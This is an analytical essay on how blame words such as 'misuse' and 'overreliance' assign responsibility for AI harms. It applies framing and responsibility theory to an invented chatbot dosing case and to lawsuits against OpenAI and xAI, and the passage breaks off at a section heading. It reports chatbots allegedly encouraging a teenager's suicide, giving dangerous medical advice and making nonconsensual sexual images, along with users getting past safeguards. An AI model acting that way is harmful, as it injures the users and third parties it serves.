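# How "misuse", "overreliance", "addiction" and "automation complacency" divide the blame for AI harms

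## What a harm frame is and how it assigns blame

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plays a part in injuring someone, journalists, investigators, lawyers and company spokespeople use a small set of words to explain what went wrong. "Misuse" means use outside what the maker intended or allowed. "Overreliance" means accepting an AI system's output, or giving it tasks, more than its reliability warrants. People who speak of "addiction" attribute the harm to compulsive use, while those who speak of "automation complacency" attribute it to a human monitor who stopped watching closely because the machine usually worked. Each word also suggests who should be held responsible, and some critics of the AI industry argue that this tends to favor the companies. That claim needs testing, because a plaintiff or regulator can also use any of these words to blame a company.

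An invented case illustrates the differences. A clinic offers its patients a "health companion", a chatbot that runs on an outside company's language model. One patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug with a weekly dose, and late one evening asks the chatbot what to do about a missed tablet. The chatbot's answer gives a daily dose. The patient follows it for six days and ends up in hospital. A nurse at the clinic, whose job includes checking the chatbot's conversations, had opened this one the morning after it took place and passed it. The terms of use forbid questions about doses. The patient had been talking to the chatbot for hours most nights, and the app sends a message every evening inviting patients back. The nurse had 300 conversations to check in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, or 90 seconds for each.

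If the company calls this misuse, it blames the patient for breaking a rule, and the remedy is clearer terms or a filter that blocks dosing questions. If the word is "overreliance", the patient was free to ask but wrong to believe the answer without checking the label or calling a pharmacist. The remedy is then a warning, some patient education, or perhaps a chatbot that shows how unsure it is. "Addiction" shifts attention from the tablet to the months of nightly conversation. Either the patient could not stop and needs treatment, or the company designed the evening messages to keep people talking and should redesign the product. "Complacency" leaves the patient out almost entirely and blames the nurse, who was there to catch the error and let it through. The clinic should then retrain or discipline the nurse, or cut the 300 conversations to a number somebody can read.

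The case is made up, but *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists unsafe treatment after a wrong chatbot answer among the near-term dangers, whether a patient or a professional accepts the answer.

### Framing

All four versions can be true. They differ in which facts they emphasize, which communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, tried to unify the scattered uses of the word. He defined framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular reading of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels the cause, atheistic aggression the judgement, and American support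 for the other side the remedy. One sentence can do several of these things, and a frame in a given text may not do all four.

A harm frame is a way of describing a harm that identifies a cause, a party at fault and a remedy. Entman's first function, defining the problem, still matters because the four terms define it differently. "Misuse" refers to a broken rule, "overreliance" to a mistaken belief, "addiction" to a habit and "automation complacency" to a lapse of attention.

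Entman stressed that what a frame leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. All four terms leave out the chatbot's wrong answer, an omission that is easy to miss. A speaker who instead chooses "malfunction", "defect" or "error" starts the inquiry with the chatbot rather than the user.

Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show how much wording can affect choices. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the sure option read "200 people will be saved", 72 percent chose it over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone. When the same option read "400 people will die", 22 percent chose it. But the participants were choosing a policy and did not have to assign blame. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Someone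 with firm views on civil liberties may reject compulsory AIDS testing however the pollster words the question.

People can frame an issue consciously or unconsciously. An engineer who writes "overreliance" may simply be using the field's usual term. Entman cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a frame is strongest once it has become a standard term, such as "affirmative action". After that, anyone who uses a different term risks sounding uninformed or not being understood.

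### The parties

Several parties could be blamed in the methotrexate case. The developer is the organisation that built the AI model or system, here the outside company. The deployer is whoever put it into use, here the clinic. The operator runs or watches the system as part of a job, as the nurse did. The user converses with it, and here the patient is both user and victim. A bystander never interacted with the system. If the patient had fainted while driving and hit a cyclist, the cyclist would have been both a bystander and a victim. One company can hold two of these positions, as when a developer sells its own chatbot directly to the public.

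*Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, sorts parties into two groups. Responsible entities create or deploy AI. Affected entities are the subject of it, interact with it, suffer from it or are excluded from it. The patient belongs in the second group. Calling the case misuse or overreliance moves the patient into the first, and calling it "addiction" can do the same. The taxonomy also shows that "user" is ambiguous. It classes a responsible party who uses somebody else's finished system as a deployer, so a fraudster who clones a voice with a commercial product is in the same category as the clinic. In ordinary speech the fraudster and the arthritis patient are both "users", so a sentence about what users should be held responsible for can be meant for one and read as applying to the other.

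### Stone's causal stories

The political scientist Deborah Stone studied the same problem in policymaking. Her article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989) classifies the explanations people give for social problems by whether the action was purposeful or unguided and whether anybody intended the result. These two distinctions give four kinds of story, and the four harm frames fit into them as follows.

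| | Somebody intended the result | Nobody intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | *Intentional cause.* Malicious misuse | *Inadvertent cause.* Misuse without malice; overreliance; complacency told as carelessness |
| **Unguided action** | *Mechanical cause.* Addiction told as the effect of a product built to produce compulsive use | *Accidental cause.* Addiction told as private misfortune; complacency told as a natural limit of human attention |

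The mechanical cell needs the most explaining. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter on Stone's scheme, quotes his description of things without a will of their own that are "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences". People can also occupy this cell when they act automatically and carry out somebody else's will. A critic who says that an app has hooked its users is alleging roughly this. But the "intended result" is then the hours of conversation, not a methotrexate overdose, which nobody at the company wanted. To move the company into the intentional cell, a critic has to show that it knew about the harm and carried on. The textbook's own example of an intentional cause is cigarette makers who kept selling after they had received evidence of the danger.

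In the methotrexate case, misuse, overreliance and complacency can all belong in the inadvertent cell of Stone's table, and so can some acts that none of the three words covers. The company chose to release a model that gets doses wrong, and the clinic chose to give one nurse 300 conversations. Both acted on purpose, but neither wanted the result. We therefore can't use the table to decide which party's inadvertence matters most, a choice that a speaker has already made by saying "overreliance".

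Causal stories can also change over time. Conis and Hoenicke (2021), in *Measles, Media and Memory*, applied Stone and Entman together to 309 articles about measles in the *Los Angeles Times* and the *San Francisco Chronicle*, from the arrival of the vaccine in 1963 to the Disneyland outbreak of 2015. They found that blame shifted from nature to government to individuals. At first the newspapers treated measles as an accident of nature. Later they described inadvertent causes, such as parents who did not understand the vaccine and governments that cut budgets without foreseeing the effect. After 2000 they described intentional causes, focusing on people who deliberately believed or spread misinformation.

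Some of that shift followed the facts. Once a vaccine exists, a case of measles is more avoidable, and somebody's failure to vaccinate becomes a better explanation for it. More surprisingly, while newspaper stories focused increasingly on individuals, American vaccination policy relied more on government, with more federal programmes and wider powers to require the vaccine. A frame can therefore dominate the news for years without the remedy it suggests becoming law, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the claim that the choice of word decides the outcome.

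### Four senses of "responsible"

Even people who agreed on the facts of the methotrexate case would soon misunderstand each other, because "the patient was responsible" can mean several things. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four of these meanings.

An act counts as *having caused the harm* if it was a necessary element in some set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Several acts can meet this test, which does not rank them by importance. The chatbot's answer, the patient's decision to follow it and the clinic's decision to offer the service all meet it. So does the nurse's oversight, at least for the tablets taken after that morning.

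A party deserves blame for a harm only if it caused the harm, could in practice have done otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. It must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people owe one another.

*Owing compensation.* To win a negligence claim, the most common kind of compensation claim in English-speaking legal systems, the injured person must show that the other side owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the duty covered that kind of harm. By contrast, strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness, and an employer can owe damages for an employee's negligence. The clinic might have to pay for the nurse's mistake even though no manager did anything wrong.

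One kind of responsibility is *having a duty to prevent the next case*. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that come with a position. They propose four checks for whether such a duty is reasonable to assign: it should be clear, fit the context, be something the person can do with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties.

Causation is necessary for blame and liability but not sufficient for either. People easily forget this. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. A chatbot can be a cause and can have a task, but on this account it cannot bear moral blame, legal liability or a duty, since it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. "The AI did it" may be true as a statement about cause, but it doesn't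 identify who is to blame, who is liable or who had a duty.

A frame can be right in one of these senses and wrong in another. "Overreliance" is accurate as a statement about causes, because the patient relied on the answer and would not have overdosed otherwise. It is much more doubtful as a statement about blame. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models deliver fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else, which makes errors hard to detect. If the patient had no good reason to doubt the answer, the knowledge condition fails. The word is also nearly useless as a guide to preventing the next case when it points only at the patient, because only the company and the clinic can protect the clinic's other patients.

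With "misuse", the patient did break the terms, but a company that sells a "health companion" should expect patients to ask it about their medicines, and a rule in the small print does not cancel its duty to plan for that. With "addiction", a stronger compulsion makes the word a better causal explanation but a weaker accusation against the person, because compulsion reduces the control that blame requires.

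For the nurse, the check on whether a duty is achievable does most of the work. If nobody can reliably catch a dosing error in 90 seconds, 300 times a shift, the nurse had a duty on paper that the clinic should not have assigned, and much of the blame for the failure moves to whoever set the number. Porter and colleagues worry that clinicians will become "liability sinks", absorbing the legal cost of faulty AI advice because the nearest human is often the easiest one to sue. (The moral counterpart is the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", an operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.)

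The distinctions also clarify the criticism that these words protect companies. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that talk of individual conduct deflects attention from corporations and governments, and that a disclaimer such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info" shifts the work of checking onto users. They do not excuse users altogether, and say that lawyers who cited invented cases in court rightly faced penalties.

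Those two positions are compatible in principle. A lawyer can deserve blame for not checking while the developer has a duty to make fabrications rarer, and neither fact reduces the other. Damages are different, because a court that divides them is dividing a fixed sum. Maitra and colleagues reply that attention is also limited, so stories about individuals crowd out stories about systems in public debate. Their evidence comes mainly from research on climate discourse. The finding may well apply to AI, but that still has to be shown.

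### A word that went missing

Researchers who studied automation in cockpits and control rooms had terms for these problems long before chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories, one of which applied only to the people who design and install it.

| 1997 term | What it meant | Whose conduct | Usual term in AI debates |
|---|---|---|---|
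| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | Operator | Use |
| Misuse | Relying on automation too much | Operator | Overreliance, or complacency where monitoring fails |
| Disuse | Neglecting or underusing automation | Operator | Underreliance, "algorithm aversion" |
| Abuse | Automating tasks without due regard for the effect on human performance | Designers and managers | None in common use |

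Parasuraman and Riley repeatedly traced operators' failures back to the equipment and the workplace, even though three of the four headings describe operators. How well people monitor a machine depends partly on their workload, how reliable and consistent the machine is, and how visibly it displays its own state. Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, which often happen because a designer forgot how rare the dangerous event is.

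Suppose the clinic installs a warning light that catches 99 percent of dangerous answers and goes off wrongly on 5 percent of safe ones, and that one answer in a thousand is dangerous. In a thousand answers, the light will come on about 51 times, and about 50 of those will be false alarms. A nurse who learns to ignore it is guilty of disuse in the 1997 sense, but the habit follows from a threshold that somebody else set.

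Abuse covers decisions made by people other than the operator. Designers automate what they can, managers install it, and the operator is left with whatever tasks remain. In the methotrexate case, the chatbot took over answering patients, and the nurse was left to read 300 transcripts. Parasuraman and Riley added that this kind of abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse, so a bad decision by a designer or manager can make the operator's error more likely.

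Later writers kept the operator's half of this typology. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summarised the research as showing that operators often underuse automated aids and often rely on them too much. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, described flawed partnerships between people and machines in terms of misuse and disuse. Two decades later, Ibrahim and colleagues applied the typology to language models and presented it as two opposite failures, disuse and misuse. They still discuss the substance of "abuse", including interfaces without friction, models that cannot reliably express uncertainty, and organisations that treat AI systems as authoritative. But they list these as factors that influence overreliance, so the fault they name is still the user's.

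The meaning of "misuse" has since changed. In 1997 it meant trusting a machine too much, usually in good faith. In AI debates it usually means using a system in a way its maker did not intend or allow. Maitra and colleagues use it in this sense when they predict that after a misuse people will blame the user's unethical conduct and overlook weak guardrails. The methotrexate patient would have met the old definition simply by believing the chatbot, but the new one requires a breach of the terms. The word therefore now suggests wrongdoing, which it did not before.

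No term has replaced "abuse". "Design defect", the lawyers' term for a flaw in how a product was designed, covers the model and the evening messages but not a manager who gives one nurse 300 transcripts. "Moral crumple zone" describes the person who absorbs the blame but doesn't name the original fault. Anyone who thinks the clinic and the company automated this job badly needs a whole sentence to say so, while one word is enough to blame the patient or the nurse.

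## Misuse: when the maker says the product was used wrongly

In AI debates, "misuse" covers at least three different situations. The first is crime. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and a survivor and a widow have since sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over help the chatbot allegedly gave him. The second is breaking the terms of service, which OpenAI accuses Adam Raine of doing. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide, also in April 2025, after long conversations with ChatGPT. The third is when a user is harmed by using the product in a way the maker did not intend. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong and dangerous medical advice, mixed with religious counsel, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He says he put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the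 arteries of the lungs.

The word "misuse" fits the gunman best, because he meant to hurt people and the people he shot had no dealings with OpenAI. It accurately describes what he did, but it leaves open whether the company should have noticed him.

The word "misuse" fits Adam Raine's case less well, because the person accused of misuse is also the person who died. The word also covers both crimes and breaches of contract, although a breach of contract is much less serious than a crime.

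The claim of misuse hardly works for the pastor. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibit automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review, and a lawyer could perhaps stretch that to cover a man who let a chatbot talk him out of seeing a doctor. But OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) lists "navigating complex healthcare systems" among the ways people improve their lives with ChatGPT, and asking it about symptoms is not far from that. The complaint against the pastor would have to be that he believed the answers, which is overreliance.

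### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Their son had first used ChatGPT for homework and later treated it as a confidant. They alleged that it discussed suicide with him in detail and encouraged him. They also said that OpenAI could identify and stop dangerous conversations, and already used that technology to block requests for copyrighted material.

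Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family in the autumn, expanded on this. The lawyers alleged that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster dependence by remembering intimate details, acting like a human and affirming whatever the user felt. They said ChatGPT had once refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 it took suicide off its list of disallowed content. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90 percent confidence, but no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted his parents. To pre-empt the misuse defence, the complaint also states that Adam was using the model "in a reasonably foreseeable manner".

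OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Its lawyers called the death a tragedy but wrote that it "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Insurance Journal (2025). They said Adam had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it, and that people he had reached out to ignored him. They also said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people.

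The lawyers then wrote that, if anything could count as a cause, the harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Futurism.

OpenAI pointed to several rules. Users under 18 needed a parent's or guardian's consent. Users also could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", a rule quoted in *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, and OpenAI said that Adam had got around its guardrails. The company also cited its ban on using the service for suicide or self-harm and a help page telling users to check ChatGPT's output. A 2024 version of the policy already told people not to use the service to harm themselves. OpenAI put the ban's current wording, which covers "promotion or facilitation", into effect on 29 October 2025, six months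 after Adam died.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the court needed the rest. It had submitted the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision.

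On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge combined the case with eleven other suits and paused them all until a coordinating judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by December 2026, under Judge Ethan Schulman. Before any argument about misuse, the suits raise the central question of whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

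### The argument, premise by premise

Stripped of the legal language, the misuse argument has four premises.

1. The terms forbade the use.
2. The user did it anyway.
3. The harm depended on the forbidden use.
4. A maker does not answer for harm that comes from forbidden use.

If all four hold, the maker is not to blame. Each can fail separately, and in the Raine case at least the last three are doubtful or disputed.

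A company may argue that its terms forbade the use. This is usually true, but the company wrote the terms, and it can add a line whenever it wants more conduct to count as misuse. Users can't negotiate. The clinic's imaginary "health companion" came to forbid questions about doses in this way. Terms are useful for informing honest users of the limits and for giving the company grounds to close an account. But they record how the company would prefer the product to be used, and the company may have built a product that invites the uses they forbid.

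The Raines' lawyers make roughly this point with OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In the February 2025 version, as Edelson PC quote it, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to be supportive with users in distress and to "never change or quit the conversation". A company that writes instructions for conversations about suicide expects its product to have them. OpenAI could reply that it expected people looking for support, not people looking for help to die. That difference is real, but it is hard to apply to months of chats in which one person may have wanted both.

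Adam was 16, so he broke the age rule unless his parents had agreed to his using ChatGPT. Whether he "bypassed" anything is disputed. OpenAI says he did, while the family's lawyers say ChatGPT often gave no warning at all, sometimes not even in a first exchange on the subject.

The counts of more than 100 referrals and 377 flags can both be correct, because ChatGPT wrote the referrals while software flagged the messages. OpenAI offers the referrals as proof of care, and they are some evidence of it. But they also show that the system repeatedly identified a boy as at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the word "unforeseeable" in the same filing.

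**The harm depended on the forbidden use.** Suppose a man with an expired licence crashes because his brakes fail. He broke the law by driving, but a valid licence would not have prevented the crash. The age rule may be like the licence. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who brought three of the coordinated suits in their own names, are adults, yet they allege injuries from the same design. But a parent asked for consent might have refused or kept an eye on the chats. The rule against bypassing safeguards is more closely connected to the harm. If Adam could get certain answers only by bypassing them, that helps explain the harm.

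The misuse defence is also in some tension with OpenAI's main defence, because if ChatGPT played no part in the death, neither did misuse of it. Lawyers may argue both in the alternative, which is why the sentence about misuse starts with an "if". Defendants also tend to list every defence they might want later, because they risk losing any they leave out. The list of five kinds of improper use is therefore weak evidence of what anybody at OpenAI believes about Adam Raine. As a public account of why he died, though, the two defences are inconsistent.

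**A maker does not answer for forbidden use.** Most of the argument's weight rests here, and as a general rule it is false. A ladder company can print "do not stand on the top step" on every ladder it sells. People will stand on the top step, the company knows it, and if the step snaps under an ordinary adult the printed words don't settle who is to blame. The family's lawyers state California's test in similar terms: a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Permission does not come into it. (A later section covers how courts turn a user's misuse into a share of the damages.)

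OpenAI's phrase blurs this distinction. "Unauthorized" use breaks the contract, "unintended" use departs from the product's purpose, and "unforeseeable" use is use the company had no reason to expect. Only unforeseeable use meets the test. A teenager who signs up for ChatGPT without asking his parents is an unauthorized but foreseeable user. The lawyers who asked the Superior Court of California to combine the cases cited a Pew Research finding that twice as many teenagers were using ChatGPT for schoolwork as in 2023.

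The family also objects that the harm was preventable. The copyright comparison supports this, because if OpenAI could make ChatGPT refuse one kind of request outright, it could presumably have done the same for another. The 377 flags are weaker evidence than the total suggests, since only 23 of them, about 6 percent, were high-confidence. Still, 23 high-confidence flags from one account seem like enough reason for somebody to look.

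### Warnings and determined users

OpenAI has two serious replies. One is that it warned him more than 100 times. Those warnings deserve some weight, as a warning on a medicine bottle does, but how much depends on what came before and after each one. The family says its chatbot referred him to a crisis line and then offered to keep talking about the same plan, which would be a poor warning. The full transcripts would be better evidence than either side's count.

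The other reply is that no product withstands every determined user. This is surely right, since nobody could sell a chatbot if it counted as defective whenever somebody could trick it. But the user's responsibility for the result depends on how hard they had to try. Someone who spends days disguising a request to defeat a well-made filter bears a large part of it, while someone who simply keeps talking does not. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI has itself blamed safety failures on long conversations in which the early warnings wear off. The law firm regards that explanation as a distraction from the decision to drop the old refusal rule. But if OpenAI is right, the safeguard fails under heavy ordinary use, even when the user isn't trying to defeat it.

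Safeguards also have drawbacks. In October 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. The Raines want OpenAI to restore the earlier outright refusal. That might have saved their son, but it might also shut out people who find it easier to confide in a chatbot first. A group of clinicians who wrote to OpenAI in September 2025 recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and directing the user to people who can help.

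The misuse argument is strongest when a user deliberately defeats a reasonable safeguard, and it has almost no force when the terms of use merely prohibit something the product readily does. The public evidence doesn't yet show which was the case in Adam Raine's last months.

### When the user is a criminal

The misuse defence can arise when a user commits murder. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

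That summary contains nothing about terms of service. The victims never accepted any, so OpenAI cannot answer their claims by pointing to a breach of those terms. Its defence must rest on what it knew and what it owed to strangers. A widow whose husband died in the attack has also told the court that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, reported a separate federal suit that a survivor filed that August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies.

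"We could not have known" is a good defence when it is true, but it is harder to use in the case of Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. The families who sued OpenAI that April say it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026). On 7 December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss these suits as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the company argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's special duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

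The refusals count in OpenAI's favour when judging the chatbot's behaviour, but they don't support a claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble. OpenAI does have a serious argument against reporting every alarm. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, and most alarms would send the police to people who were writing fiction or venting. This is the problem of the nurse's warning light on a larger scale. A duty to report only the few accounts that look most worrying after closer review is much easier to defend, and the families argue that this account was one of them.

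### Grok's undressed photographs

In January 2026, xAI went from blaming users of its chatbot Grok to changing the tool in less than two weeks. Around New Year, users of X, the social network xAI owns, were asking Grok to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures showed children. On 3 January Elon Musk, who controlled both businesses, wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated the threat and said it would remove illegal material, suspend accounts and work with the police. Musk and X put the fault entirely on users and treated punishment as the remedy.

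On 9 January X restricted Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. The British prime minister's office objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These measures also applied to subscribers.

X and xAI blamed users before changing the tool, but an xAI employee had written on 2 January that the team was looking at tightening the guardrails. Grok's account had also posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", which was the chatbot's reply to a prompt. Some journalists reported it as a company apology, though it could have been posted without anyone at xAI approving it.

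Musk was right that the users did something wrong. They made sexual pictures of people who had not agreed to it, and few would say they needed a better filter to know that was wrong. But most of them typed a request in public and Grok carried it out, without their having to get around any safeguard, although xAI's own policy forbade pornographic depictions of real people. The later fix suggests that an earlier one was possible. American courts generally refuse to treat a repair as proof of earlier negligence, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. Outside court, readers can draw the inference more freely, and it seems fair here, since undressing photographs was a well-known abuse of image generators long before 2026.

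### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 keeps the word "misuse" but makes it a much weaker excuse. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Providers (the Act's word for developers) have to plan for such use even if they never wanted it.

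Providers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and medicine, must run a risk-management process for as long as the systems are in use. They must estimate the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. In the instructions, they must tell deployers about foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Human oversight must also cover foreseeable misuse.

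The definition of "intended purpose" takes into account the provider's promotional and sales materials as well as its instructions and technical documentation. If the company in the methotrexate case sold its chatbot as a "health companion", that phrase helps to establish the purpose, regardless of any terms about doses. Even if a court decided that dosing questions fell outside the purpose, it could still treat them as foreseeable misuse.

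The definition's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" is open to dispute and may not cover an elaborate deception by a skilled attacker. The risk-management duty applies only to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot doesn't become one just because people confide in it. The Act mainly imposes duties backed by regulators' fines, and doesn't set the compensation a court should award an injured patient. Within these limits, the Act contradicts the fourth premise of the misuse argument, that forbidding a use ends the provider's responsibility for it.

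### The causes that "misuse" and "accident" leave out

Safety researchers often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system does harm nobody wanted. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe objected to this division in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, when a person behaved badly or a system behaved unexpectedly, and away from the conditions that made that step likely. They called these conditions, such as competition between companies or states, structural causes.

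Nuclear deterrence is one of their examples. Suppose AI made it much easier to locate an enemy's hidden missiles. Governments might then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, before losing their own missiles. A war could follow even though no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one for a purpose its makers would have rejected.

The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. Edelson PC allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing short and launched it under competitive pressure from Google and others. If so, part of the explanation for what happened to Adam Raine is that the market rewards the company that ships first, and replacing one executive or banning one user would not change that. Parasuraman and Riley's lost category of "abuse" also traced harm beyond the user, but only as far as designers and managers, while Zwetsloot and Dafoe examine the pressures on designers.

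Developers can excuse themselves by pointing to structural pressures at least as well as by alleging misuse, so Zwetsloot and Dafoe's objection doesn't straightforwardly favour the critics of AI companies. Saying "everyone was racing" spreads the blame so widely that nobody has to accept any of it, but a company that shortened its tests still chose to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing about how to prevent harm, and for that purpose they seem to me plainly right that two categories, accident and misuse, are too few. For deciding who owes what to whom afterwards, pressure from competitors is at most a mitigating circumstance.

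### Misuse as the developer's problem

In the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish, "misuse" has almost the opposite effect to the one it has in OpenAI's court filings. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities the developers will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework lists a group of risks under the heading of misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy cover much the same dangers, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

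Under this reasoning, the possibility of criminal use creates duties for the company. The developer describes an ability that would give an attacker serious help and tests each new model for signs of it. If a model has the ability, or the developer can't rule it out, the developer must put safeguards in place before release. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections on this basis, including filters for weapons-related requests and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these protections, but it could no longer rule this out.

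Every such attack would break the developer's terms, but none of these companies gives that as a reason to do less. They do the work because somebody is likely to break the terms. The work is also no longer purely voluntary, since a California law known as SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it.

Under these frameworks, the developer usually chooses the thresholds, runs many of the tests and decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. The frameworks also cover only very large harms. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A single teenager's suicide or a school shooting falls far below that level.

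A company can consistently promise stronger safeguards against a plague than against a single death, because the stakes are so different and safeguards have drawbacks. But OpenAI has accepted that it must build defences against people who break its rules, so it can't also claim that forbidden use is, in principle, solely the user's responsibility. It must either give another reason for building too few defences in Adam Raine's case or show that the ones it built were good enough.

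## Overreliance: when the user is said to have trusted too much

A company can accuse a customer of overreliance even when the customer has broken no rule. Whether the Florida pastor was wrong to believe ChatGPT depends on how much trust its answers deserved, and people who use the word "overreliance" seldom specify that.

### Where the definitions put the cause

According to Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, a guide for teams that build AI products, users accept wrong or incomplete outputs "typically because AI system design makes it difficult to spot errors". This places the cause in the product, even though Microsoft sells such products.

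Two of the guide's lead contributors had earlier described the problem differently. In *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) defined overreliance as users starting to accept incorrect AI outputs, which leaves the cause open. Two years later, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu attributed it to users underestimating their own performance or overestimating the system's. Passi and Vorvoreanu worked for Microsoft throughout, so the description probably changed more because of the intended readers than because of new findings. Someone writing for designers will stress what designers can fix, while a lawyer defending Microsoft against an injured customer would have little reason to describe the problem that way.

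Ibrahim and colleagues also use more than one definition. Their main one is reliance on a language model beyond its "warranted capabilities". They sort the causes into features of the model (such as flattery and a confident tone), of the surrounding system (such as an interface that shows no uncertainty) and of the user (such as inexperience or a dislike of effortful thinking). But when they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, for cases of overreliance, they defined it as relying on AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This second definition describes only the user's failure to check and omits the contributions of the model and the interface.

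The researchers agree that overreliance is defined by what people do, regardless of how they feel. A programmer who accepts insecure code has overrelied even if the code made them uneasy. People also rely on machines for reasons other than trust, such as saving time or getting through a workload. The nurse in the methotrexate case had 90 seconds for each conversation and may not have particularly trusted the chatbot. Saying she "trusted it too much" would be a guess about her state of mind, and her caseload explains what she did at least as well.

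### Who decides how much is too much

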